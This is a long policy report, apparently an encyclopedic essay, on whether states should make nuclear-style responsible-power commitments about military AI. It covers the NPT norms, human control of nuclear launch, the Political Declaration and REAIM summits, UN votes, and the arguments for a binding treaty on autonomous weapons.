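# Military AI and nuclear-style norms: should states make responsible-power commitments?

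## Military AI and the idea of a responsible nuclear power

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces develop or use, from software that schedules spare parts to software that recommends what to bomb. The US military was already using a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool to plan the movement of people and supplies in the 1990s. But AI was far from a strategic priority before 2017, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a paper by a Harvard study group (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025). That year the Pentagon founded Project Maven to bring machine learning into its intelligence work, China published a national AI plan, and researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's general-purpose language models.

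No global agreement regulates these uses. Nuclear weapons are an obvious precedent to consider, because the states that hold them have long accepted, at least in words, that they have a duty to keep the weapons under human command, guard against accidents, keep them out of other hands and stay in touch with rivals. A responsible-power commitment is a pledge by a state with a dangerous capability about how it will hold, use, secure or share it. Whether states with advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and their expected successors) should make such pledges about its military use depends a good deal on what military AI is and what the nuclear pledges contain.

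### Four kinds of military AI

Decision-support systems analyse information and recommend targets or actions to a human, who decides. One current example, the Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, which used neural networks to recognise and classify possible targets in battlefield data. The data company Palantir later took over the project, and the system is now central to NATO's intelligence and surveillance programme. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems do related work with satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage. Human control is the requirement that people make, and are able to make, the decision to use force. A large part of the dispute over it concerns how meaningful a person's final decision is when software supplies the list of targets.

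An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Air Force's Loyal Wingman concept comes close to this. One operator directs several uncrewed aircraft, which Mishra and colleagues describe as sharing data and adapting to threats in flight. Whether such an aircraft is an autonomous weapon depends on whether a human selects its targets, so a change in software or orders can change its classification.

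Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which leaders order, use or withhold nuclear weapons. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). AI could be used at many points. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) lists early warning, intelligence, communications, and the missiles and aircraft that carry the warheads.

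No state has announced a fielded system, so the example here is a stated plan. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. Six months later Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications or its formal launch procedures. The two statements are consistent if the AI stays in the analysis that surrounds the formal procedure, which is where Shanahan expects trouble. An intelligence estimate drafted with a chatbot, or an image classifier's error in a conventional unit, could shape what a president believes in a crisis without anyone in the room knowing.

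The remaining kind is the general-purpose model. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations with little human help. General-purpose models can also write and inspect code, so armed forces can use them to find weaknesses in enemy networks. Nobody builds these models as weapons, but they are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Private firms own most of the best ones. Google, Meta and OpenAI initially barred military use of their models but have since lifted those bans, which Mishra and colleagues think will help smaller states that cannot afford to train their own.

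### What a responsible nuclear power is supposed to do

The central text is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, known as the P5. All other members give up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

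The NPT does not define a responsible nuclear power. The idea developed around the treaty, and scholars have had to reconstruct it from what states do and what they criticise each other for. Sullivan (2014), in *Is India a Responsible Nuclear Power?*, argues that a state must meet the norms of legitimate nuclear behaviour and that other states must recognise that it does. Leveringhaus and Sullivan de Estrada (2018), in *Between Conformity and Innovation*, draw four benchmarks from the NPT: not spreading nuclear technology, not testing, upholding the norm of non-proliferation, and upholding the norm of non-use. They add two from outside the treaty, a "duty of care" for arsenals and reactors and restraint in a state's nuclear doctrine.

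In practice there are five expectations, of which secure command is the least controversial. The official doctrines collected in *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for the top leadership. Under these doctrines, only the prime minister can authorise use in Britain and only the president can in France and Russia, while Chinese units answer to the Central Military Commission. In India the power belongs to a political council under the prime minister.

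A responsible power also prevents accidental and unauthorised use. France, Britain and the United States promise to keep their weapons "under persistent positive control" and to have procedures that give leaders enough time to think in a crisis. China describes safeguards in storage, transport and training. Outsiders can confirm little of this. The European Leadership Network (2025), a think tank, urged the three Western powers to lead on "fail-safe" measures, which guard against launch by mistake or without authority, and to tell their parliaments and allies more about them.

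The doctrines differ in how far they restrain nuclear threats and use. Under a no-first-use pledge, a state promises not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy has used them first. Under a negative security assurance, it promises not to use them, or threaten to, against states that have none. China makes both promises without conditions. India declared no first use in 1998, but India's Prime Minister's Office (2003) published a doctrine that keeps the option of nuclear retaliation after a major biological or chemical attack.

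None of the other P5 states promises no first use. France is deliberately vague about which interests it would defend with nuclear weapons, and it reserves the right to a single "nuclear warning" strike. Russia's 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use against a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory. Under the same doctrine, Russia could also use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones and they cross its border. The 2018 US posture review widened nuclear deterrence to cover "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", but assured non-nuclear states that keep their non-proliferation commitments that the US would not use nuclear weapons against them. Britain's assurance, restated in 2025, excludes states in material breach of the NPT. Britain may also review it if chemical or biological weapons, or "emerging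 technologies that could have a comparable impact", make that necessary. That wording does not mention AI, but it is broad enough to cover advanced AI one day.

Article I of the NPT plainly forbids the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes to transfer nuclear weapons or help others make them, and India follows this rule voluntarily. In 2004, however, international inspectors found a Chinese warhead design from the 1960s in Libya. It had arrived through the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

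The last item on the list is communication with rivals, which can be as simple as a meeting. In December 2024, experts from the P5 met in Dubai. The Chinese chair described the meeting as a candid discussion of nuclear doctrines, in a statement that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints in *P5 Conferences* (2026). Three months earlier, China had told several countries in advance that it would fire an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, so that nobody would mistake the test for an attack.

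### Who claims the label

The fullest Western statement of what makes a nuclear power responsible is *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for that year's NPT review. The three states accepted a "special charge to be responsible custodians of nuclear weapons" and condemned Russia's nuclear rhetoric over Ukraine as irresponsible. They also undertook to keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use. They did not mention AI, but most discussion of AI and nuclear launch now starts from this commitment to human control.

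The word "responsible" is common in NPT diplomacy. Dee (2025), in *Nuclear responsibilities and the NPT*, counted 330 uses of it and related words at a two-week preparatory meeting in 2025. France called itself a "responsible nuclear weapon state", China a "responsible country" and Britain a "responsible nuclear nation". The United States said it was committed to responsible behaviour and that some of the others were not. Dee distinguishes four meanings of the word: blame for past events, a duty for the future, an identity a state claims, and a way of acting. Much of the disagreement arises because states claim the identity for themselves and use the word to blame others.

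For the three Western powers, responsibility mostly means keeping weapons safe, maintaining clear command, publishing doctrine, and being willing to negotiate verifiable limits. They consider this compatible with keeping the option of first use. China takes almost the opposite view. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), its State Council Information Office bases the country's claim to responsibility on no first use, on an arsenal at the "minimum level" that security requires, and on never having stationed nuclear weapons abroad or extended a nuclear umbrella over another country. It treats openness about intentions as more useful than openness about numbers.

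Both versions have changed in practice. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that China repeated its claim to keep its nuclear forces at a minimum level while US intelligence alleged that it had put missiles into a third of the silos at its new bases. A bigger arsenal does not break China's no-first-use pledge, but rivals plan against its forces and will give the silos more weight than the white paper. On the Western side, President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would add warheads and stop publishing their number. Strictly speaking, this does not contradict the 2022 paper, in which the three powers offered transparency about policy, doctrine and budgets but not about stockpiles.

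India's case best shows how the label works. After its five tests in May 1998, much of the world treated it as a pariah. In 2005 the United States called it "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology", and in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the 45 countries that then set the terms of civilian nuclear trade, opened that trade to India even though it remained outside the NPT. India had helped earn this treatment by stopping its tests, tightening its export controls and not sharing its nuclear technology. But Leveringhaus and Sullivan de Estrada point out that Washington also justified the deal by shared democratic values and economic interests, and overlooked benchmarks that India had not met. The image also helped Indian diplomats set their country apart from Pakistan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), though it did not win India a seat in the suppliers' group.

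India still calls itself a "responsible nuclear-weapon State". Its disarmament ambassador, Anupam Ray, used the phrase at the United Nations in *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray* (2025) and added that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Its foreign secretary repeated both points in Geneva, according to News On AIR's *Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri stresses India's commitment to responsible use* (2026). Meanwhile, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put India's stockpile at 190 warheads, up from 180 a year before, and judged for the first time that some were deployed, 12 in all, The Week reported in *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026).

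Sullivan thinks that seeking the title of "responsible nuclear power" encouraged India to behave better, which is a real argument for having such a title. A drawback is that the strongest states decide who gets it.

### Five forms of restraint, and how firmly they bind

"Restraint" can mean several things, and people who argue about military AI often have different ones in mind. The AI entries below illustrate what each form of restraint could look like.

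| Form | What it does | Nuclear example | Possible military AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Rules out a weapon or activity altogether | The 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons | No autonomous weapons that target people |
| Numerical limit | Caps how many a state may have | New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026 | A ceiling on attack drones, or on the computing power behind a model |
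| Rule on use | Leaves the weapon in place and restricts when or how a state may use it | No first use | Only humans decide on nuclear launch |
| Safety practice | Lowers the chance of accident, error or theft | Positive control over warheads | Testing before deployment, and a reliable way to switch a system off |
| Confidence-building measure | Reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons | Advance notice of missile tests | A hotline for incidents with autonomous craft |

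Any form of restraint can carry any degree of legal force. A unilateral pledge is a promise that a state can withdraw on its own. India's moratorium on nuclear testing, for example, works as a ban but is only a unilateral pledge. A political declaration is a text that several states endorse without legal obligation. A treaty creates legal duties for the states that join it. For instance, the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires each new member to declare whether it has ever owned nuclear weapons, as the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *TPNW* (2026) shows.

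China has pursued no first use unilaterally, bilaterally and multilaterally. It pledged on its own not to use nuclear weapons first. In 1994 it and Russia declared that neither would use them first against the other, and that year it also sent a draft no-first-use treaty to the other four nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. According to China's State Council Information Office, China was still asking those four states in July 2024 for a treaty or, failing that, a political statement.

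A pledge can also lose credibility without anyone breaking it. In 2019 India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that no first use was the policy "till today" and that the future "depends on the circumstances", as Panda reported at the time. India has since restated the policy, but Pakistani planners would still be unwise to disregard the remark.

Human control over nuclear launch is the rule where nuclear and AI policy most clearly overlap, but commitments to it have not gone beyond the two weaker levels. India has pledged it unilaterally, the three Western powers affirmed it together, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did so in a non-binding statement in November 2024. The 2026 NPT review conference could have extended the commitment to more states, but it was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without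 Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. InDepthNews reported that negotiators had already dropped the language on AI in nuclear command from the draft, after Russia alone had opposed it in earlier versions.

### The question and four answers

Should states with advanced military AI accept commitments like those expected of nuclear powers, and if so, what form and legal force should these take? Supporters of voluntary commitments want the leading AI powers to make pledges and joint declarations now, since these can be agreed quickly and can become norms. Supporters of a binding treaty want it to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, because they doubt that states will keep voluntary promises that become inconvenient. A third group would control the technology itself, treating the most capable models and the chips that train them somewhat as states treat weapons-grade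 uranium. Opponents of special restraint argue that the existing law of armed conflict is enough, and that a state that holds back gives an advantage to rivals that do not.

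## The case for voluntary commitments by AI powers

The first argument for voluntary commitments is that treaties are hard to secure now. New START has ended, and the latest NPT review conference failed. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the Cold War model of arms control will work among three large nuclear powers with unresolved disputes, and adds that domestic politics could stop a treaty before or after signature. A pledge avoids much of this trouble because leaders can make one in a joint statement, without ratification by a legislature or prior agreement on inspections.

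Rivals also give up less by pledging to restrict their conduct than by limiting their capabilities. A state that promises to leave the launch decision to a person keeps its missiles, AI models and chips, and gives up an option it probably did not want. That matters because governments do not yet know which military uses of AI will prove decisive, and few will renounce a capability whose value they cannot estimate.

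Pledges can also remain relevant as technology changes. Negotiators who defined dangerous models by their size or training method would have to keep revising the definition, but a pledge that "a human decides on nuclear launch" made sense for Soviet warning computers in 1983 and still makes sense for language models. Perry World House thinks people overstate the problem of AI's speed of change, because armed forces absorb new technology over "years rather than months". It also sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins, because testing standards for commercial models are already partly public and governments could refer to them in an agreement without exposing secret programmes.

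The point about slow absorption applies to early-warning systems, which take years to buy and certify, but not so well to chatbots, since an analyst can start using one long before the ministry has a policy on it.

### Five nuclear commitments and their AI versions

Some nuclear commitments carry over to AI better than others.

| Nuclear commitment | What an AI version would require | Where the parallel fails |
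|---|---|---|
| Human control of launch | A person decides on nuclear use, and perhaps on other attacks that could start a major war | Nuclear use is one rare decision at the top; armed forces decide on conventional strikes constantly and at many ranks |
| Locks against unauthorised use | Codes or credentials to arm an autonomous weapon or run a military model, and tight security for the model itself | A stolen copy has no lock, and a lock does not stop an authorised system from malfunctioning |
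| No transfer | No military models or targeting software for outsiders, and no help in building them | The technology is dual-use, private firms own much of it, and some of it is public |
| No attack on the other side's nuclear command | No AI-enabled cyber operations or autonomous strikes against warning and command systems | Some of these systems have other uses too, and spying looks like preparation for an attack |
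| Notice of accidents | A prompt message to a rival when an autonomous system strays, misfires or stops responding | Operators may not recognise an AI failure, and an attacker can pretend to have had one |

The norm of human control over nuclear launch can be applied to AI almost unchanged, but extending it to all use of force is much harder. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* explains that, under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a human is "in the loop" if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A human "on the loop" can stop an attack, but the weapon does not wait for approval. A ship's defences against incoming missiles may have only seconds to react, so navies would not accept a pledge to keep a human in the loop everywhere. Such a pledge would amount to a ban on autonomous weapons. A narrower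 pledge would have to name the decisions it covers, such as strikes on the territory of another nuclear power.

Locks are a weaker parallel. Many US warheads carry coded switches that prevent arming without the right code, and engineers could build something similar into an autonomous weapon. But an AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file can run it without the original controls. Locks are also meant to stop a rogue officer, whereas much of the worry about AI is that an authorised officer will switch on a system that then does something nobody expected. The AI version would therefore need testing and a reliable off switch as well as access codes.

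Russia's nuclear weapons in Belarus show how a state can stretch a rule against transfer. In its national report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia wrote that control over its weapons "is not transferred to anyone". On that reading, Russia can base them on an ally's soil without breaking the treaty. The newsletter Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026) notes that statements by the Belarusian president have been in some tension with Russia's claim. In a roughly equivalent arrangement for AI, a government or company can keep a model on its own servers and let an ally use it without handing over the file. A state could promise to share its military models only in that way.

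A no-transfer pledge on AI would leave out a great deal, including models that anyone can download, such as those of DeepSeek, whose model the researchers in Xi'an used for military simulations. Many governments also want more sharing of military AI, including the training and advice that would help smaller armed forces use it safely. The pledge would need to offer them something comparable to the access to civilian nuclear technology that the NPT promises states that forgo nuclear weapons.

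The nuclear powers have no general pledge against attacking one another's nuclear command, but AI strengthens the case for one. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI can make cyber operations against nuclear command more powerful. Related systems have also been attacked physically. In 2024 and 2025, Ukrainian drones with AI guidance damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. A pledge among nuclear powers would not have covered Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons and, while under invasion, had little reason to make such a commitment voluntarily.

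Cyber operations raise a different difficulty. Su and colleagues describe three dangers that Chinese and American experts have discussed: spying inside nuclear networks, attacks on shared civilian and military systems that accidentally disrupt nuclear operations, and third parties who want to provoke a conflict. An intruder collecting information looks much like one preparing sabotage. A pledge could still keep each side's operators out of systems that serve only nuclear forces. Of the five commitments, however, this one is the most demanding for military planners, because it rules out operations that some of them may want to keep available.

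A commitment to notify other states of accidents is the easiest to add to existing arrangements. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* lists crisis hotlines and notice of missile launches as typical risk-reduction measures. Even Russia keeps some of these. *Strategic Simplicity* notes that Russia's 2026 report dismissed new risk-reduction measures as useless in present conditions but listed the notifications and communication lines it would maintain.

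Notifying a rival that an autonomous aircraft has crossed its border is harder than announcing a missile test, which has a date and place known beforehand. The aircraft's operators may not know for hours whether the cause was a software fault, a jammed signal or a hacker, and telling the rival would reveal a weakness. The rival may also not believe the message, since an attacker would also say "our drone malfunctioned." But an attacker can say that without any agreement, so a duty to notify adds little risk, and it would help when the malfunction is real.

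### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The broadest existing pledge is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The United States introduced it in February 2023 at a summit in The Hague as a list of 12 proposals, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. One proposal was that designers should give military AI the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", along with a way to disengage it. The final version has ten measures, including legal review, oversight by senior officials, operator training and rigorous testing. It omits the first draft's clause on human control over nuclear weapons.

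The endorsing states agree that military AI must comply with international law and that they should use it "within a responsible human chain of command and control". Most of the document's measures are worded as things states "should" do, and it has no inspectors, deadlines or penalties. Vergun reported in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, written for the Pentagon's news service, that 47 states had endorsed the document by late 2023. China and Russia were not among them.

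The Declaration's standing under the Trump administration is unclear, but the administration has opposed similar texts. In 2024 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution encouraging states to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI in the military domain. In November 2025 it voted against the successor resolution, which passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also opposed. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that US diplomats feared a path towards "centralized control over a critical technology", although the 2025 resolution's main practical step was a three-day meeting. The Declaration has no expiry date, so it can remain in place even if the United States, its sponsor, loses interest.

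The other main instrument is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), each of which produced its own political declaration.

| Instrument | Who endorsed it | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 47 states by late 2023, including the United States | China, Russia |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | A group including the United States, China, France and Britain | Russia |
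| REAIM, South Korea, 2024 | A group including the United States, France, Britain and Pakistan | China, Russia |
| REAIM, A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | 35 of the 85 states taking part | United States, China |

The 2023 statement was very general. For example, its signatories saw a need to exchange more lessons about reducing risk. The organisers had excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. In 2024 the summit produced a longer "Blueprint for Action", in which the endorsing states called human control over nuclear weapons "especially crucial". The Blueprint's nuclear clause used the same words as the 2022 American, British and French paper.

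The 2026 summit, held on 4 and 5 February, put more weight on turning principles into practice, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. Its declaration received 35 endorsements (Pandey, 2026, *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*), but neither of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, endorsed it. Some delegates blamed tension between Washington and its European allies, which also made other governments hesitant, Dawn reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Jin, a commentator cited in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, says China declined because it found terms such as "responsible use" too vague and thought the framework would favour the Western states that had moved first.

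China had already declined to endorse the 2024 text, and the American absence in 2026 followed a change of president, so politics explains at least part of why the great powers stayed out. The move to a more practical text may also have played a part. This is a bad record for people who hope that broad pledges will gather support over time, though the narrower pledge on nuclear launch has done much better.

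### Human control over nuclear weapons

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body advising Congress and the president, recommended that states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Britain promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons whatever AI it used. Two months later it joined the United States and France in the fuller pledge in the 2022 working paper, which covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use.

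*U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons* reported that in May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, called the U.S. pledge "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior" and invited China and Russia to match it. Six months later, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first time Washington and Beijing had jointly endorsed the principle. Their wording is narrower than that of 2022 because it covers the decision but not the information on which a leader bases it.

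The Arms Control Association has collected other governments' versions of the commitment. The US Congress declared in its defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's nuclear decisions, which covers what happens after the decision. In a November 2025 white paper, China wrote that humans must "take the ultimate responsibility" and keep all relevant weapons systems under their control. Pakistan supports the principle and urges every nuclear-armed state to endorse it, and India made its own pledge. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. The broad American version therefore survived a change of government under which other AI pledges fared worse.

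Russia was late to affirm human control over nuclear weapons, and it seems willing to describe its own practice but unwilling to let a joint text define it. In comments to the United Nations on military AI, it accepted human control over weapons with AI as "an important constraint" but opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. Later, in its report to the 2026 NPT conference, it wrote of "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" and called this approach "an absolute constant". Strategic Simplicity described this statement as apparently new for Russia and expressed hope that it would make agreement at the conference possible, but Russia opposed the draft's language on AI.

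Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states without a clear public position. The other seven made the pledge in some form within about four years, which is a success for voluntary diplomacy.

In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution sponsored by Mexico, UN General Assembly member states demanded human control and oversight over all nuclear command, control and communications systems until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons. They urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they ensure this. The policies should state that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The member states also asked nuclear-armed states to inform international forums about their measures, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security.

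The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France said on behalf of itself, Britain and the United States that they could not support the resolution because it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. In the next sentence, it repeated the three powers' 2022 pledge. Their complaint has some basis, since the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament and its verification, not for command systems. Still, it is a weak reason to reject a text so close to their own policy. Russia argued that the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves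 first. Pakistan thought the text missed some of the risks and ignored differences in how nuclear states run their systems and what they disclose.

*Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues more convincingly that the nuclear powers wanted to avoid new expectations about their conduct, even non-binding ones. They had been happy to state the principle themselves, but the resolution would have led outsiders to ask how they applied it.

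### How AI can shape a decision that a human makes

Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports a missile attack with high confidence. A second program compares possible responses and displays three. Because the machines work quickly, the briefing is short and the officers expect a quick answer. The president then chooses. This process complies fully with the Biden–Xi statement, although software has supplied the warning, narrowed the options and influenced how long the president had to decide.

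Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argues that this indirect influence may be more dangerous than giving AI authority over the weapons. People tend to trust machine outputs too much (automation bias), and an AI recommendation can look more objective than a colleague's opinion, particularly under pressure.

The best-known false alarm shows why the quality of the warning matters. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system reported American missiles on the way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a malfunction, partly because it showed only a handful of missiles. An AI system that merged many sensors into a single confident estimate might hide the odd detail that made him suspicious, or it might catch the error before he saw it. Nobody can be sure which, because there have been too few nuclear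 crises to train or test such a system on. RSIS adds that good results in simulations may not carry over to real operations, and that an enemy could corrupt the training data without anyone noticing until a crisis.

Faster detection could give leaders more minutes to think, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. It could equally encourage them to rely on launch on warning, a posture in which a state fires its missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive. Leaders would then have to base their decision almost entirely on sensor data. AI has no direct link to such postures yet, but several nuclear-armed states have explored using it for early warning.

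The US military already uses some AI in the work surrounding nuclear decisions. In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to its mission because they help it interpret large streams of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes him and warns that speed may weaken human oversight of both the decisions and "the plans that support them". Staff write those plans long before a crisis, so a person can make the final choice freely but still be choosing among options that software helped to write years earlier.

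The 2022 pledge goes further than the Biden–Xi statement because it also covers actions that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons. But it includes only "critical" actions, and no government has fully explained which those are. It is unclear, for example, whether using an algorithm to sort satellite images counts. Some states may think it is enough for a human to supervise the system and be able to intervene, while others want a human to approve each action.

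### What more specific pledges would contain

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 mostly try to fill that gap. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states, in pairs or larger groups, identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising. The states would then define human oversight for each function, such as warning or targeting, and support it with reliability tests, safety standards and oversight bodies. Su and colleagues recommend starting with small, near-term goals and using existing forums such as REAIM.

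The Arms Control Association goes further and proposes negotiating a binding declaration on human control, along with operational best practices. A binding declaration would go beyond voluntary commitments, but states could adopt the practices without it. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

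A pledge detailed enough to matter might require officers to tell the president which parts of a briefing came from AI, and a trained analyst to look at the raw sensor data before an AI warning went up the chain of command. It might also require planners to keep a set of options that no software had ranked, and bar anyone from treating a faster assessment as a reason to shorten deliberation. States could do all this without giving up a weapon or a model, but they would have to describe procedures that nuclear powers normally keep secret. This makes Pakistan's point about differing disclosure practices a serious obstacle.

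Progress has been slow. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear-armed states were not holding active talks in mid-2026 on how to apply or enforce the principle. In September Shanahan called the Biden–Xi statement "an important starting point" and hoped that the coming meeting between Trump and Xi would begin the harder work.

### Whether pledges change anything

Critics say such pledges require no sacrifice, because no leader wants to hand the launch decision to a machine. They add that outsiders cannot see inside a command bunker, and that a state can abandon the promise by no longer repeating it. Perry World House, which favours cooperation, concedes part of this. It observes that governments have found an algorithm that launches weapons by itself "relatively easy to disavow" but have still not formally renounced it.

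Supporters point out that pledges can enter domestic policy, as the American one did when Congress put a version of it into the defence act. That gives legislators a standard to hold officials to and officers grounds to object when a new system falls short. Pledges can also spread, as this one did from three Western powers to China, then to India and Russia, which used its own wording. They also give officials a reason to meet. The endorsers of the Political Declaration hold expert exchanges, share practices and help one another build capacity, according to UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Advice on testing may help a small armed force buying its first AI targeting tool more than a treaty clause would.

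The 2025 votes are also evidence that non-binding texts have an effect. If such texts had none, the nuclear powers could have voted for Mexico's resolution and ignored it. Six of them voted against it and three abstained, presumably because they expected other states to cite it against them. But the vote also supports the critics, because the nuclear powers accepted the principle while they controlled its meaning and resisted when other states asked for details.

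The reply is therefore strongest for human control of nuclear launch. That promise matches what leaders already want and mainly protects against drift, such as a future government automating a little more each year because a rival seems faster. The reply is weaker for the broader pledges, which cover weapons that armed forces do want. Supporters can point to laws, meetings and more careful language, but they have yet to identify a weapon or command system that a state redesigned, delayed or withdrew because of its pledge.

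## The case for a binding treaty

Advocates want a binding treaty because voluntary pledges have not restricted the weapons themselves. The best-known advocates are the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based guardian of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. By late 2026 about a hundred governments were at least open to their proposal. The proposal is narrower than the pledges because it covers only autonomous weapons. It would not apply, for example, to an officer who spends twenty seconds approving a list of targets from a decision-support system.

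### Killing by machine, and who answers for it

The moral argument is that a machine should not choose to kill a person, however accurate it is. In August 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. A soldier who fires at someone has at least judged that this person is an enemy. When a weapon fires because camera data matches a stored profile, nobody has made that judgement or decided that this particular person should die. An ICRC expert cited in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

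This argument does not depend on accuracy, so better software cannot answer it, and it will not persuade people who care mainly about how many civilians die and expect machines to kill fewer. Another objection is that older weapons raise the same problem, because an artillery crew rarely sees the people it kills. Supporters can reply that the crew at least chose the place and the moment, and that most states have banned the anti-personnel mine, the older weapon that comes closest to choosing its own victim. But states banned mines mostly because mines maim civilians for decades after a war, so the ban is weak evidence that governments accept the moral argument. The ICRC does not rely on the moral argument alone. In 2024 its president also cited the danger to protected persons, who include civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers.

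The argument about accountability is more practical. Suppose an autonomous drone strikes a school bus that it mistook for a troop carrier. A court normally has to find intent or knowledge to convict someone of a war crime. The officer who launched the drone meant to hit troops, the programmer wrote the code years earlier, and a machine cannot stand trial. Commanders can be guilty of crimes they should have prevented their subordinates from committing, but a drone is not a subordinate and has committed no crime. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* adds that users probably will not know whom or what the weapon will strike, which makes it even harder to blame them.

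The gap in accountability is only partial. A state remains responsible under international law for what its armed forces do and owes compensation for unlawful harm. An officer who launches a weapon with no idea what it will hit may also be reckless. But autonomy makes it easy to blame the software, and a treaty could remove that excuse by requiring users to understand and limit the weapon.

The third argument is that voluntary pledges bind only the states that choose to follow them. Supporters sometimes leave out that treaties also bind only the states that join, but treaties bind those states more firmly. Parliaments write them into criminal law, courts can apply them, and leaving takes a formal act. Under the 1997 landmine treaty, a departing state has to explain its reasons and wait six months or, if it is at war when the six months end, until the war is over.

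### What a treaty would prohibit and what it would allow

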